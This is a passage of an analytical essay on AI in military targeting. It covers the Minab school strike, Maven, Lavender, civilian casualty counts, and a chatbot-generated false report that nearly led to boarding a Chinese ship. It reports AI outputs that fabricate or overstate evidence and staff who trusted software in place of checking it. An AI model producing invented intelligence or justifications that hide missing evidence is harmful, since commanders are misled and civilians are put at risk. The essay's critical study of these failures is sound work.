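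Schmitt thinks critics give too much weight to the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's output, because they are only one of several steps professional armies take to verify a target. That is a fair point, but a later step can correct a misidentification only if someone examines the evidence again, and the officers who spoke to +972 said nobody had to do so for junior militants. Schmitt relied on media reports and Israel's description of the system, and says he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel used it in individual strikes. He too finds it especially troubling if analysts accept whatever the software produces.

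### Legal justifications written by software

In March 2026, Military Times reported that Claude, working inside Maven, drafted "automated legal justifications for each strike". The Decoder, relaying the Guardian, wrote instead that Palantir's system used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, says the Pentagon reportedly used AI to evaluate whether targeting was legal. These three accounts may not be independent, because they may go back to the same few reports. Defense One (2026) cautions that public discussion has misunderstood Claude's role at Central Command, where it is one part of the larger Maven system.

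None of these accounts includes a sample of the text or describes what military lawyers did with it. A draft may only save typing if a lawyer checks it against the original evidence, but it is much more dangerous if the lawyer signs it after a quick read.

If an officer asks a language model to justify a strike on a shed, the model will probably produce a paragraph for each legal duty. It may write that analysts verified the shed's use through several sources, when the target folder contains only one photograph and two summaries of it. It may also write that there is no evidence of civilians in the shed, which would be true even if nobody had looked for them. Lawyers may be more likely to notice that evidence is missing when they write the justification themselves than when they read a finished draft.

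A model could help a lawyer evaluate a strike rather than justify it. For example, it could list every fact that the legal conclusion depends on, link each one to an original document and mark those for which it finds none. The lawyer would still have to open the documents, but the list would show which facts to investigate, whereas a finished justification mainly leaves the lawyer to sign it.

### Fewer people to object

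Staff changes have also weakened the American checks. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he wanted lawyers who gave sound advice and didn't act as "roadblocks". In September 2025, he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, to help with a backlog of cases. That figure doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have advised on strikes.

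Military Times cites a Politico report that in February 2026 Hegseth cut about 90 per cent of the workforce of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps US forces reduce civilian casualties. He also cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. The war with Iran began at the end of that month and averaged about 380 targets a day. At that rate, ten people working eight-hour shifts would have had nearly 13 minutes for each target, and one person would have had 76 seconds. The team may never have been meant to look at every target, but one person can't investigate many suspected mistakes in a campaign of that size.

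Hegseth has defended looser controls in general as a way to make the forces more lethal. In September 2025 he told senior officers that he was ending "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The argument is serious, since a lawyer who delays a lawful strike on a launcher may get people on the lawyer's own side killed. But it supports quick advice from well-informed lawyers, and cutting the people who study civilian harm makes advice less informed without necessarily making it quicker.

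The evidence is weak for Military Times' further suggestion that the cuts removed the people whose job was to verify the data behind the Minab school strike. The outdated record apparently came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and neither of the two offices that Hegseth cut was responsible for updating that agency's database.

### Who answers for an honest mistake

Suppose the commander attacks the shed on the software's recommendation and kills six apple packers. The commander's liability depends first on what they knew or should have known. Woodcock and Dorsey describe the test as whether the assessment was reasonable for a military commander and whether the harm was foreseeable. The attack may have been a tragic but lawful mistake if the commander had the evidence checked and saw no reason for doubt. It was probably unlawful if they knew the record was ten years old and ignored a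 warning from the analyst.

An unlawful attack isn't always a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a crime generally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked them. A commander who sincerely believes a shed holds rockets doesn't intend to attack civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so a commander who deliberately ignored an obvious risk might be guilty by that standard. Carelessness is usually a matter for military discipline.

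The software can make it harder to establish what the commander should have known. In the shed case, an engineer chose the threshold, an analyst accepted the label, a data manager left an old record in place and a lawyer relied on the folder. Each may have behaved reasonably given what they could see. SIPRI calls this the "many hands problem" and suggests remedies including audit trails and clear chains of command. Woodcock and Dorsey also worry that as fast, automated targeting becomes normal, investigators will accept more of its mistakes as reasonable.

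The state can't avoid responsibility by blaming one of these people. Schmitt points out that a state is responsible for its armed forces even when their members exceed their orders. It can also be responsible for a failure that no single officer could have seen, such as relying on a database that the state knew was outdated. But the state must have broken a rule, so if everyone took all feasible precautions and the mistake was reasonable, it can argue that it owes the packers' families nothing. It may still pay them voluntarily. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner.

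The developer is the least likely to answer for the mistake in court. In the Vincennes case, families of the victims also sued companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the claims against both the government and the companies, partly because American law bars suits over the military's wartime combat activities. Human Rights Watch relies instead on the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which expect companies to take extra care in conflicts but aren't legally binding. A developer could face prosecution for knowingly helping to commit a war crime, which is very different from selling software with a poorly chosen threshold.

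Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a CSIS panel that a commander will ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". This rule is clear and gives commanders a reason to insist on good evidence. It is less fair to a commander if the software company concealed a known defect or the command bought a system whose errors nobody could detect in the time allowed. In those cases, an investigation should be able to cover the people who tested, bought and approved the software as well as the person who approved the strike.

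### Whether the existing law is enough

Those who think the existing rules are adequate can point out that the rules apply regardless of technology. An attacker has to verify a target whether a spy, a drone pilot or a program proposed it. Schmitt sees nothing inherently unlawful in the Gospel or Lavender and thinks they can help armies comply by finding evidence that a tired analyst would miss. He considers it arguable that failing to use them would sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions. It would be hard to defend a commander who did not use an available program that could have found a report that the shed was full of apples.

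Critics reply that the rules depend on a person having enough time and information to apply them. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that fast targeting systems remove both, even when a person formally approves each attack. Human Rights Watch wants states to clarify how the existing rules apply and identify where new ones are needed. The ICRC starts from existing law and accepts that further legal, policy or operational measures may be necessary.

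The existing legal duties in attack seem strong enough to prohibit the worst practices described so far, without a new treaty. A 20-second check that establishes only that a target is male doesn't meet the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, at least if the army could have waited. Violations are hard to prove, though, because the attacker holds the logs, the target folder and the lawyer's advice, and usually keeps them secret.

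The law has clearer gaps before and after the attack. States outside the Protocol may have no duty to review targeting software during its development, and even the Protocol's parties disagree about whether they must. Victims of an honest mistake may have no claim against anyone. A state could fix much of this through its own policy, without a treaty on autonomous targeting. It could review decision-support software as the United States already reviews weapons, compensate people harmed by mistaken attacks even when the attack was lawful, and require each target folder to list the original evidence the lawyer opened.

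## What strikes already carried out show about civilian harm

If a school is listed in a target folder as a naval building, a missile that destroys it will pass the damage assessment after the strike. To find the mistake, investigators have to establish what the building was, who died there, what the attackers believed about it and where that belief came from. To judge a whole campaign, they also have to examine strikes that nobody has complained about.

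The Libertarian Institute's *CENTCOM ‘Locked Down’ Investigation Into Strikes on Iranian School* (2026) summarises a CNN report that the US military did a damage assessment of its strike in Minab but didn't complete its standard review. The military opened a separate inquiry instead.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). They counted two missiles, while *Do not forget Minab* (Tehran Times) reports at least three. The Trump administration first blamed Iran. But *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab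 school strike* (Zee News) reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have.

The school building used to belong to the naval base next door, which the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps runs. Satellite pictures show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, apparently by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a picture from 1 December 2025 in which people are visible in front of the school. The base had new gates and what were probably new guard posts.

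Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base. An attack on that base could have been lawful, and the base would have been a real target even if the blast had killed children next door. But the school was a false positive, because the Defense Intelligence Agency's data labelled the building itself as a military target, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Jerusalem Post. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission also concluded that US forces had aimed a Tomahawk at the school.

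Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News that the pupils were children of Guard sailors and that Iran uses civilians as shields (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Even if she is right, a sailor's child is a civilian, and Iran's conduct would not make the school a lawful target.

### How the building stayed on the list

The US military develops its targets from a central database called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people updating it by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the Minab site in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. Three sources told CNN that officials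 had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The New York Times found that the pictures in use were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the school already had its own walls, entrances and football pitch. Newer pictures might have helped, but someone who looked closely at the old ones could have seen that the building was no longer an ordinary part of the base.

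In late February, Central Command was looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such target lists, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes.

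Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered the optional vetting by outside agencies. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. If the agencies did vet the targets, they missed an error that was visible in public records.

No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site either. These specialists help commanders draw up no-strike lists and check that targets are military, according to Michigan Public (2026). Their review wasn't mandatory but had become routine. The officials blamed the lack of review on the staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. They didn't know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

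The figures for Central Command, a cut from ten specialists to one, may also overstate the loss. Cooper told senators that the other nine were still working to reduce civilian casualties, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut*. ProPublica reported, in an article carried by Talking Points Memo, that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

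### Counting the dead

The published death tolls differ, partly because some cover only children and others everyone who died.

| Who gave the figure | When | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Early March | 150 students |
| Minab's prosecutor | 9 April | 156, including 120 students |
| Iranian officials, in a Reuters report | May | More than 175 children and teachers |
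| UN fact-finding mission | September | At least 156 |
| Bloomberg | September | More than 150, including at least 123 children |

Tehran Times gives both 168 and the prosecutor's later count of 156. The UN mission cited the prosecutor, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, so its figure doesn't independently confirm that count. In March, Reuters couldn't confirm the ambassador's figure, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.

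Zand doubted the early Iranian figures because only the government had confirmed them and because locals spoke of 65 dead boys at what the press called a girls' school. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, so the press probably described the school wrongly. Airwars published the names and ages of the dead, which is a better check because others can look for duplicates and mistakes. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100. The best-supported total seems to be roughly 150 to 160 dead, about 120 of them children.

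### The official findings

The Pentagon has published no final finding. By 11 March, two US officials had told The Intercept (2026) that a preliminary inquiry blamed American forces and a "targeting error". A general from outside Central Command then took over a formal investigation. Cooper said in May that it was nearing its end. In July, President Trump said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months.

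In October 2026, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to hold the report on the Iran school strike until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both chambers of Congress had draft defence bills that would force its release, at least to lawmakers. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) says that year's defence bill was still unfinished on 17 November. On 22 November, the Pentagon still hadn't explained what caused the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays an article in The Atlantic.

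The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. On Minab, it concluded that US forces hadn't done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence", which matters because carelessness alone is rarely a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

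### Old data, fast software or both

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the people who gathered the intelligence and kept the target list. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the compound would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list the US had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can search far more information, including the business listings in which the school appeared.

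The strongest evidence for his view is how long the error lasted. The school had had its own walls for about nine years, and several reviews in that time failed to correct the record. A slower campaign would have given people only a few more weeks to find the error in the same database.

But Albergotti wrote in March, six months before officials from the investigation described overreliance on Maven. They said some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, much like the check the staff had thought they already had.

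This looks like automation bias, with staff taking the absence of a warning as reassurance. It can happen even if the software works as its maker promised. But the evidence is still second-hand. The officials are anonymous, the report is secret, and both the military and Palantir have reasons to blame someone else.

We can weigh the causes by removing them one at a time. If the database entry had been correct, the school would almost certainly have been taken off the list, with or without Maven. If the entry had been wrong but Maven had not been used, the outcome would have depended largely on how high the site ranked. CSIS estimated that the first day's pace was ten times what was possible before Maven, which would mean about 100 targets instead of 1,000. If the school was among the first 100, it would probably have been hit anyway. If it was 800th, the strike would have come later, and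 somebody might have caught the mistake.

The evidence fits a combination best. The old record made the school a target, and the hurry, together with misplaced trust in Maven, removed some of the last chances to notice. How much the software contributed is uncertain because the Pentagon hasn't published:

- how high the software ranked the site, and which data it used;
- whether a language model summarised the folder, and what it wrote about the building;
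- how long each reviewer spent on the target, and which original documents they opened;
- whether anyone ordered vetting or a comparison of satellite pictures.

Amnesty International USA quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that, whether or not the strike involved Claude, "a human made that final call, not Claude." That may be true, but he addressed only the final decision, not whether the human had read a summary that Claude wrote.

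### What 13,000 targets can show

US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, and one is known to have been a school. Nobody has published a check of the other targets, so the one known case does not establish an error rate below 0.01 per cent. The school strike became known because so many children died in a building that reporters could easily identify. If a missile destroyed an empty workshop that a database wrongly listed as a drone factory, the mistake might never come to light. An error rate of even 1 per cent would mean 130 false targets.

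Investigators could estimate the real share of false targets from a random sample. If they examined 300 targets thoroughly and found six false ones, the estimate would be 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.3 per cent. That range would correspond to between about 120 and 560 false targets in the campaign. Examining the sample would take a lot of work, particularly in Iran, but far less than investigating every strike.

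But a sample can't replace an inquiry into the worst cases. Iran had recorded at least 383 children and teenagers killed since 28 February, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed by Báo Gia Lai. Soon afterwards, an Iranian vice-president put the figure at 623 children. Both counts come from a government at war and include deaths from Israeli attacks. The 120 students killed in Minab made up nearly a third of the lower count, yet a random sample of 300 targets would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including the Minab school.

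In the Lamerd strike, a missile scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, and 22 people died. To decide whether the strike hit a false target or harmed civilians near a real one, investigators would need to know what US forces meant to hit and what evidence they had. The same number of people died in either case, so a low rate of false targets doesn't mean few civilian deaths.

### The vehicle at Barisha

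A computer-vision program can contribute to civilian deaths by correctly detecting something that people had missed. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. Three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound, but the computer-vision program Maven detected their vehicle, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

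This account comes from Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), which draws on Manson's book for Maven's role and on NPR's interview with Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly labelled a vehicle, and an accuracy test would count the detection as a success. People then had to decide quickly whether the vehicle was a threat, with little information about who was inside. Without Maven, the three men might have driven past unnoticed.

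A vehicle near a raid can also carry armed men, and failing to spot it could get soldiers killed. Barisha is a single case, and the evidence for Maven's part in it comes mainly from one book. But the case shows why better detection doesn't automatically reduce harm. Someone has to judge each additional object the software finds, and there may be little time to do that in the middle of a raid.

### Somalia before and after Maven

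Shabibi writes mainly about Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. Its models had first trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone video. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan, which had a higher profile at the time.

In the version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that The Intercept published in November, Shabibi (2026) claims that civilian deaths rose after the military introduced Maven, and that there is no evidence it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The military keeps secret how many strikes used Maven's algorithms, so Shabibi can compare the periods before and after its arrival, but not strikes with and without it.

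Comparing civilian deaths before and after Maven arrived does not isolate the software's effect, because a lot else changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Commanders there no longer had to show that each target threatened Americans or be nearly certain that no civilians would die. Both changes could raise civilian deaths even without the software.

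The number of strikes also grew, from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, according to US Africa Command. If the average strike had been as dangerous to civilians in 2019 as in 2017, deaths would still have risen by 80 per cent. Civilian deaths per strike would be a fairer measure. But Maven may have led to more strikes by finding more targets, and dividing by the number of strikes would then hide part of the harm it caused.

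The nine months between the new rules and Maven's arrival could help separate their effects. If deaths per strike rose in spring 2017 and then stayed level, the rules would be the likelier cause, whereas a rise only in 2018 would make Maven more plausible. But the numbers are so small that chance alone could produce a change. If each strike had a 10 per cent chance of killing a civilian, 30 strikes would produce three such cases on average, and anything from one to six would be unremarkable. Trump also loosened the rules for parts of Yemen in 2017, so Yemen might offer another comparison, but outsiders would have to know whether forces there used Maven.

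More scrutiny can raise the number of known civilian deaths even if the true number stays the same. Africa Command first acknowledged civilian deaths from its Somalia strikes in April 2019, after Amnesty International had published an investigation.

Shabibi's second claim is therefore stronger than the first. People who argue that Maven made strikes safer need evidence, and the public record from Somalia contains none. But the record also doesn't show that Maven caused the increase in deaths, which might have been larger without it. The rule change alone is a good enough explanation for the increase that readers shouldn't infer cause and effect from the Intercept article's title.

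### Software that could spare civilians

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA who has spent years studying how US forces come to kill civilians, found that mistaking civilians for fighters was a leading cause of civilian deaths in Afghanistan. He treats these deaths separately from those of civilians who are near a valid target. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), he and Andrew Ilachinski suggest software for both problems. It could warn that people have entered the area since civilian harm was estimated, that a building looks different from the picture used in planning, or that the crew is following a different object from the one approved. It could also recognise protective symbols such as a red cross.

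A simple computer check might have prevented an American gunship's attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, counted 42 dead. The hospital was on the no-strike list. The aircraft's equipment had pointed the crew to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description they had. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but didn't notice the match. A computer could have compared the coordinates with the list in well under a second and sent the crew an alert to hold fire.

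When one of these programs wrongly warns about a barracks, a reviewer usually loses half an hour, whereas children may die when a program wrongly proposes a school as a target. Suppose that 130 of 13,000 targets are false, and that an automatic comparison with public maps and no-strike lists flags 70 per cent of the false targets and 5 per cent of the real ones. It would raise 735 warnings, 91 of them correct. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 368 hours, or less than ten hours a day over a 38-day campaign, which is little time for catching 91 false targets.

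Reviewers may stop checking targets the program doesn't flag. If careful reviewers working alone would catch half of the 130 false targets, they would find 65. A program that flags only 30 per cent would find 39, so 26 more would get through if reviewers relied on it alone. The reported expectation that Maven would flag old data is an example of this risk. A command shouldn't count such a program as a safeguard until both it and its reviewers know what share of known errors the program catches.

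Minab also shows the limits of change detection. Software comparing a 2019 picture with one from 2026 would have found the school's walls, entrances and football pitch in both. The clearest changes might have been the new gates and guard posts on the base, which would have made the site look more military. A picture from before 2017 would have been a much more useful comparison, and a simple search of a public map would also have helped much more. Palantir's new feature has caught some anomalies, according to one person familiar with it, but nobody has published how many it found or missed, or how many of its warnings were wrong.

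### What a fair comparison needs

In February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Iraq's government said the strikes had also hit civilian sites. Central Command's technology chief said that Maven's computer vision had helped to identify targets. According to Airwars, this was the first time the military had publicly said so about individual strikes. The statement doesn't show which targets the software helped to identify, so nobody outside the military can compare them with the others.

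For a fair comparison, researchers would need the following for each strike:

- the tasks that software performed, such as finding the object, ranking it or summarising the evidence;
- the rules of engagement, the weapon and the number of civilians nearby;
- whether it was a deliberate or a dynamic target, and how long people reviewed it;
- who died and whether the target was false, with equally thorough investigations whether or not software was involved.

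They would also need a record of the targets that people or software rejected. Without one, they could not credit a program for stopping a strike on a school.

They would then compare strikes with and without the software in the same campaign, under the same rules and against similar targets. If commanders used the software mainly against mobile launchers in towns, strikes with it might kill more civilians because those targets are harder, even if the software helped.

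The comparison would also need about 2,300 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that software had cut the share of false targets from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Africa Command's three annual counts for Somalia add up to 145 strikes. The Iran campaign was large enough, provided that a sizeable share of its targets didn't go through Maven and could serve as the comparison group.

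A cheaper test, which would put no civilians at risk, is to replay old cases. The Pentagon could take files on targets it now knows were false, mix them with many files on valid targets, and remove everything it learned after the strikes. One group of reviewers would use the software and another would work without it, with equal time and no knowledge of the outcomes. Comparing how many false and valid targets each group rejected would show whether the software helps people notice mistakes.

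## How a false target can start a conflict between states

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from a chatbot. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

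Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command had information about the ship's cargo list from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst put it into a chatbot, which combined it with public information and secret intercepted signals and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials discovered how the report had been produced and stopped the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

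The account of the US nearly boarding a Chinese ship because of false AI-linked intelligence rests on unnamed sources. CNN had four, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes the boarding preparations to two of them. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN's questions. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* adds that the cargo was supposedly bound for Iran, which Ynetnews' longer account does not mention. Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released doesn't independently establish what happened.

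CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Commercial and government chatbots may differ little, as a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The manifest may have listed vacuum pumps, which both ordinary factories and uranium enrichment plants use, and the chatbot may have wrongly concluded that they were for a weapons programme. Catching that mistake would have taken someone who knows about pumps. If the manifest instead listed furniture and the chatbot made up the rest, anyone who opened the manifest could have caught it.

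It is also unclear why officials looked again. If a rule required a second look before troops boarded a foreign ship, the check worked, though very late. But if they looked again only because one officer felt uneasy, a similar error might not be caught next time.

### A chatbot's answer in an official format

The second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it probably did more than the first to get aircraft launched. Commanders would have hesitated over a pasted chatbot answer, but a report in the standard format normally means that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. The Maritime Executive reports that commanders treated this one as accurate. A label saying that AI had helped write it might have prompted the closer look sooner.

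Once such a report circulates, other headquarters may repeat it, and a commander can mistake the copies for separate sources, as can happen with linked tools. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. The military response can also produce what looks like new evidence. If warships start to follow a freighter, its captain may change course or call the owners, and someone watching for smugglers could easily mistake either for a sign of guilt.

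Several veteran officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts are more inclined to trust it. One source said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before, and officials said there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders act on it.

Even with good rules, the volume of reports is a problem. Suppose analysts write a million reports a year (an invented number), and one in 10,000 contains a falsehood that could send troops against another state. That makes 100 dangerous reports. Checks that stop 99 per cent of them still let one through:

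1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.01 = 1

One a year is an average, and the chance of at least one in any given year is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). If AI helps the same analysts write three million reports and the share of dangerous ones stays the same, an average of three a year will get through. To keep the average at one, the share would have to fall to one in 30,000. That might happen if the software catches more of the analysts' mistakes than it adds of its own, but there is no public count of either.

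The senators wrote that "strong tradecraft standards should ensure that no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". That is a good aim, but no check catches every error. A more useful goal might be to let through only one dangerous report in a hundred years, which in this example means stopping 99.99 per cent of dangerous reports. Two checks that each stop 99 per cent would be enough if they failed independently, which requires the two reviewers to use different evidence.

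### Hitting the wrong country's forces

A false target can also be a real warship or aircraft that belongs to the wrong state. A model trained to recognise Iranian patrol boats, with no category for Chinese ones, may label a Chinese boat as Iranian with high confidence. A check to rule out fishing vessels would not catch this error, because the boat is military. An attack would kill sailors from a country that was not in the war.

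The United States and Kuwait, which are allies, have both acknowledged a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait during the war with Iran, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, though the more common view is that it was a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. The magazine treats the case as a warning about AI, but the investigation's findings have not been published, and there is no good evidence so far that software caused the mistake.

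The incident didn't damage the alliance much, because neither government had reason to think the other had meant it. Rivals would find it harder to believe in an accident. A government would probably call the attack a mistake even if it was deliberate, so an apology alone proves little. Targeting software makes the explanation harder to check, because the attacker may need days to find out why the system picked that ship, and blaming the software would be a convenient excuse. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites James Johnson's related argument that opaque machine reasoning and shorter decision times could undermine the careful signalling on which nuclear stability depends.

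### Two automated systems reacting to each other

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon wanted more than a million dollars each for a textbook about flies. One seller's program kept setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's kept setting its price at about 1.27 times the first. Every round therefore multiplied the price by:

0.9983 × 1.27 ≈ 1.27

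The higher price reached more than $23 million before anybody intervened. Both programs did what their owners had told them to do.

Military systems could get into the same kind of loop. Suppose two states patrol a strait with drones, and each side's software sends up 20 per cent more drones than it counts on the other side. One day there are ten drones, but one program takes two birds for drones and counts 12. If the sides take turns to respond, once a minute, the count after ten minutes is:

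12 × 1.2^10 ≈ 74

The numbers would have grown even without the two birds, since ten drones would have led to 62, but a false count can start such a loop when there were no drones to begin with. The loop grows if the product of the two response factors is greater than 1. If one side sends 10 per cent fewer drones than it counts and the other sends 20 per cent more, the product is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and the numbers still rise, only more slowly, so restraint by one side may not be enough to stop the growth.

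Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, calls this danger a "flash war". The name refers to the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically if prices fall too fast. Scharre points out that no comparable authority can halt a flash war between rival states.

There is no public case of two armed forces' systems doing this. The nearest evidence is a war game that Yuna Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players took the roles of the United States, Japan, China and North Korea in a scenario where autonomous systems were widespread, and the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. One game with invented weapons can show that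 such a sequence is plausible, but not how likely it is.

A state can limit the danger on its own side by capping the number of drones the software may send, or by requiring a person to approve any response above a fixed size. A cap can leave the response too small if the other side's attack is real, and commanders will want to raise it in a crisis, when a false count is most dangerous.

### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

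Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The system gave its warning the highest reliability rating. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, and the Soviet leaders would need most of that time to decide on a response.

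Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing, though missiles that far away would still have been below their horizon. He later said he had been about 50–50 on whether the alarm was false. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

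His doubt was better founded than he thought. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on any one night was one in 100,000, that the system would detect an attack 95 per cent of the time, and that it raised a false alarm on one quiet night in a thousand. The odds of a real attack after an alarm would be:

(0.00001 × 0.95) / (0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0095

That is less than 1 per cent, despite the label of highest reliability. These numbers are invented, and the tensions that autumn would justify a higher starting figure. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Even if an attack had been ten times as likely as assumed here, the alarm would still have been false more than nine times in ten.

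Petrov kept a false report from reaching frightened people who would have had a few minutes to decide. The evidence doesn't establish that he prevented a nuclear war, though people often credit him with it. He couldn't launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to accept the alarm, the leaders would have had to order a strike, and somebody might have waited for the radars to confirm the attack.

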